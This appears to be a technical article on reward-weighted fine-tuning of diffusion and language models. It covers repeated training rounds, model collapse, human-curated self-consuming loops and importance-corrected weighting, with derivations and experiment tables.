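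The error shrinks at least geometrically with finitely many states and actions, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions. In the three-output example, each round with linear weights doubles the odds of the best output against the second best, so after ten rounds the best output has probability 99.7%. Adding a constant to the rewards slows convergence because it brings their ratios closer to 1.

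Štrupl and colleagues also pointed out that an increasing transformation of the reward can change which policy is best when rewards are random, correcting Peters and Schaal's earlier argument that a suitable transformation would leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose one action always earns 1, and another earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean reward, 1 against 2/3. But under the exponential weight $3^r$, the first has a mean weight of 3 and the second 11/3, so training favors the worse action.

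If an image's reward is a fixed number, exponential weights can't change which image is best for a prompt. But if the reward is a single score from a randomly chosen rater, exponential weights can favor an image that divides raters over one that everyone finds decent. Averaging several raters' scores before taking the exponential reduces this effect.

### An image generator as a one-step policy

Black and colleagues explicitly connect reward-weighted regression to diffusion models by treating the prompt as the state and the whole image as a single action that ends the episode.

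| | Robot arm (Peters and Schaal) | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint positions and velocities, desired acceleration | Prompt $c$ |
| Action | Motor commands | Finished image $x$ |
| Policy | Normal distribution around a predicted command | Diffusion model $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ |
| Reward | Higher for less effort | $r(x,c)$ |
| Refit | Weighted least squares | Weighted denoising |

This setting is simpler than the tasks that Peng and colleagues studied. A walking robot's actions determine which states it visits next, so their derivation has to approximate the states the new policy would visit with those the old policy visited. An image generator's images don't affect which prompts it gets next, so this approximation isn't needed. There are also no future rewards to predict, and the average reward of several images for the same prompt can serve as the baseline.

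The refit is less straightforward, because the denoising loss only bounds the log likelihood that the EM argument uses. The gain formula still holds after a perfect refit. But if training stops early, the denoising loss can fall without raising the weighted log likelihood, so the guarantee that reward never falls no longer strictly applies. Later comparisons with policy gradients on image models test how much this matters in practice.

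### Filtering as weights of 0 and 1

Black and colleagues tested filtering as well as exponential weights. For a reward that is 0 or 1, such as whether an answer is correct, filtering is the same as linear weighting. If a fraction $p$ of the samples succeed, the reward's variance is $p(1-p)$ and the gain is $1-p$, so one ideal round would raise the success rate to 100%. Real models need more rounds because they learn from a finite set of samples and don't fit them perfectly. Singh and colleagues applied the method to language models on mathematics and programming problems. Improvement slowed after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfitted the small set of training problems. They generated samples with the latest model but always restarted fine-tuning from the original one. This gave similar results on the training task to continuing from the latest model, and much better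 results on other tasks.

Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, generate a large batch in a "Grow" step, then fine-tune on the samples above a reward threshold, which rises over several "Improve" steps through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Reusing each batch for several rounds of training saves compute on generation. They keep the original human data in the training mixture to stop the model from drifting. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. These scores come from the same reward model that selected the training data, but human raters also preferred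 ReST's translations to those of the supervised baseline.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) selects samples by rank instead of using a threshold. It generates $K$ outputs for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the kept outputs and repeats. Because only the ranking matters, shifting or stretching the reward scale has no effect. Generation, scoring and training can run separately with one model in memory at a time, while PPO typically needs four for language models.

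RAFT gives each sample a weight of 0 or 1, but unlike with a fixed threshold, the weight depends on the other samples it is compared with. A sample with a higher reward than a fraction $F$ of the model's outputs ranks above $K-1$ others with probability $F^{K-1}$. If ties are negligible, the target is therefore the current distribution multiplied by $K F^{K-1}$. At $K=4$, this factor is 0.5 for a median sample and nearly 4 for the best.

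The table compares one ideal round of each method in the three-output example.

| Weight | Probability of reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 4 | Mean reward | KL from current model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.60 | 0 |
| $r$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 2.13 | 0.14 |
| $r+10$ | 0.569 | 0.310 | 0.121 | 1.67 | 0.003 |
| $\exp(r)$ | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
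| 1 if $r\ge2$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| Best of 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 2.56 | 0.52 |

The threshold moves the model further than the exponential weight does but yields less reward, because it eliminates the most common output and gives rewards of 2 and 4 the same weight. An output with weight zero also has probability zero after an ideal refit, so later rounds can't bring it back.

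A more recent variant, *ReST-RL* (2025), filters the openings of earlier answers by reward and uses them as starting points for training. The language model writes new continuations, which the method improves with online reinforcement learning instead of imitating the old ones. On programming tasks, this outperformed an earlier ReST variant and two online reinforcement learning methods.

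## What happens when the loop is repeated many times?

Each round multiplies the model's distribution by the weight again, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With perfect learning, the model ends up generating only the samples with the highest reward. Real networks also make small errors in each round, and later rounds train on samples that contain those errors.

### The number of rounds acts as an inverse temperature

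Let $q_n$ be the model's distribution after $n$ rounds, with $q_0=q$. A perfect round gives $q_n=w\,q_{n-1}/Z_n$, where $Z_n$ is the average weight under $q_{n-1}$. Applying this $N$ times gives

$$q_N(x)=\frac{w(x)^N q(x)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_N}=\frac{w(x)^N q(x)}{\int w(x')^N q(x')\,dx'}.$$

Fan and colleagues prove this by induction. For exponential weights, $w^N=\exp(Nr/\lambda)$, so $N$ rounds at temperature $\lambda$ have the same target as one round at $\lambda/N$. In the earlier example with 10% striking images, four rounds at $\lambda=1$ raise their share to 86%, and so does one round at $\lambda=0.25$. The target therefore depends on both $\lambda$ and the number of rounds.

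Each round multiplies the probability of a sample whose reward is $g$ below the maximum by $\exp(-g/\lambda)$, relative to the probability of a sample with the maximum reward. If the pretrained model has a positive probability of reaching the maximum, repeated rounds converge to the pretrained distribution restricted to the samples that reach it, in their original proportions. If only one sample reaches the maximum, the model in the limit generates only that sample.

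In the Gaussian example, the pretrained distribution is standard normal, the reward is $-(x-2)^2/2$ and $\lambda=1$. After $N$ rounds, the density is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/2-N(x-2)^2/2)$, so the distribution is normal with mean $2N/(1+N)$ and variance $1/(1+N)$.

| Rounds | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from pretrained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.50 | 0 |
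| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.45 | −0.18 | 1.68 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 2.32 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 3.77 |

The first round raises the average reward by 1.75. The 90 rounds after the ninth together raise it by less than 0.07 and remove two thirds of the remaining spread. If we treat $N$ as continuous, the average reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\lambda$, so the gains shrink as the loop removes the differences among its samples.

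The linear reward $r(x)=x$ has no maximum, so the distribution never settles. The density after $N$ rounds is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/2+Nx)$, so the variance stays at 1 while the mean rises by 1 every round. After ten rounds, nearly all samples lie above 7, a value that the pretrained model exceeds about once in 800 billion samples. A continuous reward on images always has a maximum because pixel values are bounded, but atomic coordinates are not, so a reward on them may have no maximum.

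### Fan and colleagues' experiments

Fan and colleagues compared training on a fixed set of samples with training on fresh samples from the current model, and reported that the model trained on the fixed set fell short of the best reward. This follows from the formula, because the target for a fixed set is $w\,q$ however long training lasts. A developer could in principle keep the fixed set and lower the temperature to $\lambda/N$, but too few of the samples would then carry much weight. In the Gaussian example, about 5% of the pretrained model's samples fall within one standard deviation of the ninth round's mean, compared with about two thirds of the samples from the eighth round's model.

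The simplest task was to make a model of handwritten digits generate only even ones. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. The model quickly came close to the maximum reward of 1, and lower temperatures gave less varied digits. A real classifier is slightly more confident about some even digits than others, so the loop favors those images, whereas an ideal classifier would reward all even digits equally and the loop would keep all of them. At $\lambda=0.1$, a reward gap of 0.01 changes the odds between two images by 11% per round, and by a factor of 148 after 50 rounds.

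In one experiment, a model trained on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) was rewarded for images with a small file size after JPEG compression. Without regularization, the model collapsed to nearly uniform output. Strengthening a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward.

The largest test used the image model Stable Diffusion 3, and the reward was the CLIP score, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt. For the prompt "a cat in the sky", every method without the penalty generated nearly identical images. The table gives averages over 64 samples, with diversity measured as the mean distance between CLIP's numerical descriptions of the images. The pretrained model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. ReFT is another reward-based fine-tuning method.

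| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | Diversity, no penalty | CLIP score, with penalty | Diversity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

RAFT lost more than half of the diversity for almost no gain in reward. The penalty raised both the CLIP score and the diversity for all three methods, whereas on CIFAR-10 it increased closeness but lowered the reward. Theory that assumes perfect learning doesn't predict that the CLIP score and diversity would both rise. The penalty may limit the damage from imperfect training. However, there are few samples, and the CLIP score is also the reward that the models trained on.

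### The Wasserstein penalty

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two models is the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of their outputs can achieve. Finding the best pairing is intractable for images, but any valid pairing gives an upper bound. Fan and colleagues pair the outputs that the two models generate from the same starting noise.

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two such paths, and let $s$ be the time since the samplers started. The gap can grow because the velocity fields differ at the same point, and because the samplers are at different points once they have separated. If the pretrained velocity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

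$$\frac{d\|\Delta\|}{ds}\le\|v_\theta-v_{\text{pre}}\|+L\,\|\Delta\|.$$

The gap starts at zero. Solving the inequality, squaring and averaging over the starting noise gives the bound mentioned earlier:

$$W_2^2\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta-v_{\text{pre}}\|^2\big]\,ds,$$

where the average is over the points that the fine-tuned model's sampler visits. The penalty uses the integral without the constant factor $e^{2L}$. It is easy to compute, because the training loop already has noisy points and the only extra cost is running the pretrained network on them. The combined loss is

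$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,\|v_\theta-u\|^2+\gamma\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{pre}}\|^2\big],$$

where $u$ is the usual velocity target and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the combined loss learns

At a fixed noisy point $x_t$, write $\bar w=\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]$ for the expected weight and $v^*$ for the velocity that weighting alone would teach. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

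$$v=\frac{\bar w\,v^*+\gamma\,v_{\text{pre}}}{\bar w+\gamma}.$$

The network learns a blend of the tilted and pretrained velocities. The tilted velocity has the larger share where the expected weight is high. In the first round of the Gaussian example, with $\gamma=0.2$ and $t=1/2$, the tilted velocity's share is 80% at $x_t=2$, 52% at 0 and 2% at −2. Paths through low-reward regions therefore barely change, and some of the diversity that the penalty preserves consists of poor samples.

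The blend also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by ten, so with exponential weights, adding a constant to the reward now changes the blend. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, as in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, a CLIP score of 29 would give an unnormalized weight of about 18 and leave the pretrained velocity a share of only 5%. Dividing the weights by their batch average removes this dependence.

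Mixing in a constant share of the pretrained velocity can stop the drift under a linear reward. Suppose the tilted velocity has weight $c$ and the pretrained velocity has weight $1-c$ at every point. Each round then changes the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from $m$ to $c(m+1)$ and leaves the variance unchanged. Over repeated rounds, the mean converges to $c/(1-c)$, which is 4 for $c=0.8$.

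Fan and colleagues give a different formula for the result of each round:

$$q_n(x)\propto w(x)\,q_{n-1}(x)\,\exp(-\beta D_{n-1}(x)).$$

Here $D_{n-1}(x)$ is the average squared difference between the previous round's velocity and the pretrained one at noised versions of $x$, and $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$. Their derivation assumes that minimizing an average loss $\ell(x)$ produces a model with density proportional to $q(x)\exp(-c'\ell(x))$ for some constant $c'>0$. They support this by analogy with reinforcement learning, energy-based models and Bayesian inference. But velocity regression learns conditional averages, and a high loss on a sample doesn't make that sample rarer.

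In the first round, the model starts at the pretrained one, so $D_0=0$ and the formula gives $w\,q$ for every $\gamma$, but the exact minimizer stays at the pretrained velocity as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. Without the penalty, the assumption also conflicts with the paper's first theorem. The assumption would give $q\exp(-c'w\,\ell_{\text{FM}})$, where $\ell_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching error, while the theorem gives $w\,q$. The paper tries to connect the two by treating the flow-matching error as constant or negligible. However, a negligible error would remove the weight from the formula, and a positive constant error would make samples with higher weights rarer. The exponential formula therefore does not reliably describe the target, although the experiments do support the claim that a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point.

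### Users who choose among a model's outputs

The loop can also run without a developer planning it. Image services often show four candidates for a prompt, and the user keeps one. If the chosen images end up in a later model's training data, that model trains on reward-selected samples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze this process. A user sees $K$ samples from the current model $p_n$ and picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The picks have density $p_n(x)H_n(x)$, with

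$$H_n(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)-r(x)}}\right],$$

where the $x_j$ are the other samples that the user sees. As in RAFT, this weight depends on the competition. It never exceeds $K$, so small choice sets limit how far one round can move the model. In the example with 10% striking images, one perfect round raises their share to 14% for $K=2$ and 18% for $K=4$. As $K$ grows, $H_n$ approaches the normalized exponential weight at $\lambda=1$, which gives 23%.

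Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})/e^{r_{\max}}$. If the initial model has a positive probability of generating samples with the maximum reward, the loop again converges to the initial distribution restricted to those samples. Users do not need to compute a reward or know that they are training a model.

Two experiments used a flow-matching model of CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected ones. In the first experiment, the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", and the output collapsed toward airplanes over ten rounds. In the second, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, whichever class that was. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class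 proportions became increasingly unequal even though the reward didn't specify a preferred class.

### What mixing in real data changes

A common remedy is to add reference data in every round, either real examples or samples from the initial model. If they make up a share $\rho$ of the training set, a perfect round gives

$$p_{n+1}(x)=\rho\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\rho)\,p_n(x)\,H_n(x).$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model starts at $p_{\text{ref}}$, the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value. They also prove that such a model's KL divergence from $p_{\text{ref}}$ stays bounded if the fraction of reference data, $\rho$, is greater than $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. For $K=2$ and $\rho=2/3$, the bound is 0.69 nats. The condition on $\rho$ is demanding, since four candidates require more than 75% reference data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence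 reward, where two thirds of the data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the process converges to a unique distribution under the same condition. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $K(1-\rho)$, which is less than 1. What happens with less reference data is an open question for finite $K$. For very large $K$, $H_n$ becomes $w$ divided by its average, and setting $p_{n+1}=p_n$ gives the limit explicitly:

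$$p_\infty(x)=\frac{\rho\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\rho)\,w(x)/c}=\rho\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{(1-\rho)\,w(x)}{c}\Big)^{k},$$

where $c$ is the average weight under $p_\infty$. The series shows where the limit comes from. Reference data that entered $k$ rounds ago have passed through $k$ rounds of weighting, and the limit mixes data of all ages.

In this limit, every sample keeps at least a fraction $\rho$ of its reference probability, however low the temperature. This differs from an exponentially tilted distribution, where lowering the temperature can make a poor sample as rare as the developer likes. In the example with 10% striking images, $\rho=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$ raise their share to 34%, and lowering the temperature can't raise it above 55%. This minimum may be acceptable if the poor samples are dull pictures, but it is a serious limitation if they are unstable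 molecules.

Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that without them, an arbitrarily small change can completely alter the limit. If two images tie for the best reward, both remain in the limit. But raising one image's reward by 0.01 at $\lambda=1$ multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 22,000 over 1,000 rounds.

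### Several curators and changing tastes

More than one party may select the samples. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that filters its model's outputs and a public that decides which ones to share. In this model, if the two share any favorites, only those remain in the limit. If they share none, the company's favorites survive and the public only chooses among them. The second result depends on how the two selections enter training. If both used exponential weights and both determined the next model's training data, the weights would multiply, and the limit would maximize the sum of the two rewards.

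People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move toward the model's average output after each round. With only synthetic data, the model can converge to any single item that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's distribution and the users' preferences. With enough reference data, there is one equilibrium regardless of the starting point. However, the proven guarantee is weak. When users choose with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the paper's general bound on how much a round can amplify differences between models is about 139, which on its own guarantees convergence only if less than 1% of the data are synthetic.

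These results assume that the people selecting samples are honest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 model against malicious selection.

### How errors build up when learning is imperfect

Even without a reward, repeated training on generated data changes a model. Suppose each round uses maximum likelihood to fit a normal distribution to $n$ samples from the previous fit. The expected variance is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each round, while the mean drifts randomly. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) describes similar degradation in large generative models, which stop producing rare samples and lose fidelity and diversity.

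Diffusion models also make errors in the score. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study rounds in which a share $\rho$ of the training data are fresh samples from the true distribution and the rest come from the current model. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the expected squared score error summed along a generation path, the KL divergence of the new model from its training distribution is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, with the error averaged over the new model's own paths. They also prove a lower bound for small errors, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and to a factor measuring how much of the error is still visible in the finished samples. The factor is needed because some errors cancel along the path, though usually not all of them do.

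Fresh data dilute the errors of earlier rounds. The paper measures these errors with the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average squared relative difference between two densities, which behaves like KL divergence when the difference is small. Mixing in a share $\rho$ of fresh, true data multiplies this divergence by $(1-\rho)^2$. An error made $m$ rounds ago therefore shrinks to about $(1-\rho)^{2m}$ of its original size, if the errors are small and their sum over all rounds is finite. After ten rounds, 12% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%.

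Khelifa and colleagues retrained a diffusion model for 20 rounds on a ten-dimensional distribution with five clusters. With 10% fresh data, the samples gradually spread out and the clusters blurred. With 50%, the clusters spread but kept their structure, and with 90% they stayed stable. Results on images of clothing were similar. Errors widened the distribution in these experiments, whereas repeated reward weighting narrows it. The two effects can offset each other, so a stable overall spread doesn't prove that a model hasn't degraded.

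### What a reliable reward can correct

Suppose that round $k$ multiplies the density it should have learned by an error factor $e^{b_k(x)}$. Weighting in later rounds doesn't remove this factor, so after $N$ rounds the density is

$$\hat p_N(x)\propto q(x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{N\,r(x)}{\lambda}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}b_k(x)\Big).$$

Errors from each round add up in the exponent alongside the reward. After $N$ rounds, a reward difference of $g$ between two samples contributes $Ng/\lambda$ to the difference in their exponents. Independent random errors grow only like $\sqrt N$, so the reward eventually dominates them. If the same error $b(x)$ recurs in every round, it acts like an additional reward of $\lambda b(x)$, so the loop removes an artifact only if the reward penalizes it by more than $\lambda b(x)$.

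A reward can't correct differences between samples that it scores equally. A reward for matching the prompt may be completely reliable and still let colors drift or textures degrade. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reviews earlier work in which keeping only the initial real data in a closed loop could slow the decline but not fully prevent it, while fresh real data or an outside verifier that selects samples could prevent it. A reward can serve as that verifier, but only for the properties it measures. Ferbach and colleagues tracked rewards and class proportions in their CIFAR-10 tests, so the results don't show how much other aspects of image quality declined.

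The bounds on a single round's error still hold for weighted training, with the tilted distribution as the target. Weighted training also still loses rare samples, since a reward can't restore a region the model no longer samples. The result that older errors count for less in later rounds does not apply directly, because it requires fresh samples from the target, and the developer has none from the tilted distribution. Adding ordinary real data dilutes the errors but also pulls the model back toward the untilted distribution.

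Using fewer, stronger rounds also limits accumulated error. Two rounds at $\lambda=0.2$ have the same ideal target as ten at $\lambda=1$, but an error that recurs in every round builds up only a fifth as much. However, each round then relies on a smaller number of highly weighted samples.

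## How can the loop be made to settle on a chosen distribution?

A developer can make the loop settle on a chosen distribution by also multiplying each sample's weight by the sample's probability under the pretrained model divided by its probability under the current model. Once the model reaches that distribution, the corrected weights are all equal, so training on its samples no longer changes the model. This ratio is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so practical methods replace it with one that the sampler can accumulate step by step.

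### The missing factor

Let $p_n$ be the model after $n$ rounds and $p^*$ the target, which is $p_{\text{pre}}\exp(r/\lambda)$ rescaled. Samples from $p_n$ can stand in for samples from $p^*$ if each carries the importance weight

$$W(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_n(x)}\;\propto\;\exp(r(x)/\lambda)\,\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{p_n(x)}.$$

In the first round, $p_n$ is the pretrained model, so the ratio is 1 and the plain reward weights are correct. In later rounds, $p_n$ already gives high-reward samples more probability, so leaving out the ratio applies the reward weighting again. The distribution then concentrates near the best samples, which *SIFR* (2026) gives as one of two reasons repeated reward weighting fails in practice.

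In the Gaussian example, the target at $\lambda=1$ has mean 1 and variance 1/2, and one perfect round reaches it. There, $p_{\text{pre}}/p_n$ is proportional to $\exp((x-2)^2/2)$, which cancels the reward weight $\exp(-(x-2)^2/2)$, so the corrected weights are constant and the model stops changing. Reward-only weights would instead move the model to mean 4/3 and variance 1/3. If a model has already overshot to that point, the corrected weights are larger for samples with lower rewards. A sample at 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a sample at 2, and one perfect round returns the model to the target.

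The ratio also corrects earlier training errors, which otherwise add up from round to round. If imperfect training has made an artifact twice as common as it should be, samples with the artifact get half the weight in the next round, because the corrected weight is divided by the model's actual density.

### Ratios along the denoising path

Neither $p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ nor $p_n(x)$ is available for an image, but the probability of a single denoising path is, because each step of a stochastic sampler is a draw from a known normal distribution. Suppose that at step $k$ the pretrained model would use the mean $\mu_k$, the current model uses $\mu_k+\Delta_k$, and both use the standard deviation $\nu_k$. If the current model drew the step with fresh noise $z_k$, the log of the ratio between the two densities, pretrained over current, is

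$$-\frac{\|\Delta_k\|^2}{2\nu_k^2}-\frac{\Delta_k\cdot z_k}{\nu_k}.$$

Summing over all steps gives the log ratio for the whole path. In one dimension, if $\Delta_k$ is half of $\nu_k$, a step with $z_k=1$ contributes a factor of 0.54 and a step with $z_k=-1$ contributes 1.45, so steps that fine-tuning has made more likely get less weight.

The path ratio can replace the density ratio because it is correct on average. Averaged over the current model's paths that end in $x$, it gives

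$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path})}{p_n(\text{path})}\,\Big|\,x\right]=\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{p_n(x)}.$$

The ratios of individual paths scatter around this value, which makes the weights noisier but doesn't bias them. The method needs fresh noise at each step. With a deterministic sampler, $\nu_k=0$ and the formula no longer works, so a flow-matching model needs a stochastic sampler that produces the same distribution as its deterministic one.

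### One round with corrected weights

Denker and colleagues build their method on these path ratios. They leave the pretrained score $s_{\text{pre}}$ unchanged and learn a correction $u$ to add to it. The ideal correction is the extra term from the second section:

$$u^*(x_t,t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log h(x_t,t),\qquad h(x_t,t)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)\mid x_t\big].$$

The function $h$ is the average weight of the finished samples that the pretrained model generates from $x_t$. Adding its log gradient to the score steers the sampler toward states from which high-weight samples are likely. This construction, Doob's h-transform, can condition any random process on how it ends. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps.

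1. Generate complete paths with the current model, adding up the log path ratio along the way.
2. Add $r(x_0)/\lambda$ to the log ratio, which gives the log of the weight $W$ up to a constant. Accept the sample with probability $\min(1, W/c)$.
3. Put the accepted samples in a buffer of fixed size, removing the oldest when it is full.
4. Draw batches from the buffer, add fresh noise, and refit $u$ with the ordinary denoising loss for $s_{\text{pre}}+u$.

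The threshold $c$ controls how many samples are accepted. If $c$ is at least as large as the largest weight, step 2 is classical rejection sampling, and the accepted samples follow the target exactly. For images, a $c$ that large would reject almost every sample, because a few weights are far larger than the rest. Denker and colleagues therefore set $c$ to accept a chosen share $\rho$ of the samples, usually between 10% and 60%. Samples with weights above $c$ then all count equally, so a round may move the model only part of the way to the target.

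The buffer reduces the number of new samples needed each round. If the developer removes random samples instead of the oldest, the buffer acts as a moving average of past models, and the theorem below extends to it. There is no such proof for removing the oldest samples, but doing so converged faster in tests and gave similar final results.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns the free energy of a distribution $P$ over paths:

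$$\mathcal F(P)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{pre}})-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(x_0)]=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)-\log Z.$$

Here $P^*$ is the pretrained path distribution tilted by $\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)$, so lowering the free energy means moving closer to the target. Denker and colleagues prove that the first half of a round, accepting samples by the rule above, cannot raise the free energy. The second half, refitting on the finished samples, cannot raise it either, because the refit keeps the distribution of finished samples and restores the pretrained model's distribution of paths leading to each one.

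The proof assumes exact refitting, meaning that $u$ is the best possible correction for the full distribution of accepted samples. A real network trained on a few hundred images doesn't satisfy this. The theorem also proves only a decrease, and a decreasing quantity can level off above its minimum. The paper's introduction goes further than the theorem and describes the tilted distribution as the limit of the loop.

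A short calculation supports that description in the ideal case. With exact refitting, all paths to the same sample have the same ratio, so $W$ depends only on the finished sample. The accepted samples have density $p_n\min(1,W/c)/\rho$, and dividing $p^*$ by this density gives the next round's weight:

$$W_{\text{next}}(x)=\rho\,\max\big(W(x),\,c\big).$$

While some weights exceed $c$, the largest weight shrinks by the factor $\rho$ every round. Once no weight exceeds $c$, all the new weights are equal and the model matches the target exactly. If no weight exceeds $M$ at the start, reaching the target takes at most $\ln M/\ln(1/\rho)$ rounds, rounded up.

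For the model with 10% striking images, setting $\lambda=0.25$ gives a target share of 86%, so striking images start with a weight of 8.6. Accepting 30% of samples per round raises their share to 33% in the first round and 86% in the second, where it stays. Uncorrected weighting at the same temperature raises the share to 86% in one round and 99.7% in two.

In practice, Denker and colleagues also add a penalty $\alpha\|u\|^2$ to the loss to preserve diversity. At each noisy point, this divides the correction the model would otherwise learn from the accepted samples by $1+\alpha$. The effect is negligible at $\alpha = 0.001$, which they used for handwritten digits. At $\alpha = 2.5$, which they used for Stable Diffusion, only 29% of the correction remains, so the loop can no longer settle on the tilted distribution.

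### Tests on toy distributions and digits

The cleanest test started from 25 equally likely clusters on a square grid, for which the exact score is known. The five targets kept or reweighted some of the clusters, such as the diagonal, the four corners or a checkerboard. Denker and colleagues defined the reward as the log ratio of target to starting density, so the tilted distribution at $\lambda=1$ was the target itself. The learned clusters closely matched the intended locations. On the diagonal target, the model's distance from the target fell steadily over ten rounds. Each round accepted 80% of samples, and at that rate the ideal calculation allows up to eight rounds for a target of five equally likely clusters.

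For handwritten digits, the reward was a classifier's log probability of the desired digit. Across five digits, 91% to 98% of the generated images belonged to the right class. The main comparison was with a method that minimizes the free energy directly by simulating paths. In the paper's table, importance-corrected training had the higher accuracy on three of the five digits and the better FID on two, although its average FID was better (32 against 41). These results are more mixed than the paper's description of importance-corrected training as consistently better. Both methods received the reward's gradient as an input to the network. In a second experiment, the reward was 1 if the classifier chose the right digit and 0 otherwise, so it had no useful gradient. Accuracy was still 89% to 96%.

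The temperature sweep for the digit 2 shows the trade-off between accuracy and variety. FID here uses the digit classifier's features, so the values are not comparable with FID values for photographs.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Accuracy (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 1,458 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 934 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 98.3 | 85 |
| 0.25 | 98.5 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 99.1 | 151 |
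| 0.01 | 99.0 | 150 |

At high temperatures, the trained model barely differs from the pretrained one. Accuracy hardly changes between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, but the digits look increasingly alike at the lowest temperatures. When the reward is a log probability, the target at $\lambda=1$ is, by Bayes' rule, the distribution of twos, so an ideal loop with a good classifier would have its best FID there. The best measured FID was at $\lambda=0.5$, which suggests that the trained models didn't match their targets exactly.

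In a test of the theorem on sharpening low-resolution photographs of flowers, the free energy fell in every round, even though the refits were not exact.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The largest experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model with about 800 million parameters, separately for each prompt. The reward was ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. In each of 25 rounds, the model generated 128 images, of which about 13 entered a buffer of 64, so the model learned from roughly 320 images in total.

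Denker and colleagues compared the result with DPOK, a policy gradient method with a KL penalty, and with *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024), which uses the reward's gradient. The table gives averages over 100 images for the prompt "A green colored rabbit." Diversity is the average dissimilarity between CLIP's numerical descriptions of the images.

| Method | Reward | Diversity | Training time | Peak memory |
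|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −0.207 | 0.154 | none | 9 GB |
| Best of 6 images at use | 1.334 | 0.149 | none | not reported |
| Importance-corrected training | 1.462 | 0.051 | 7 hours | 16 GB |
| DPOK | 1.621 | 0.065 | 28 hours | 34 GB |
| Adjoint Matching | 1.706 | 0.050 | 4 hours | 36 GB |

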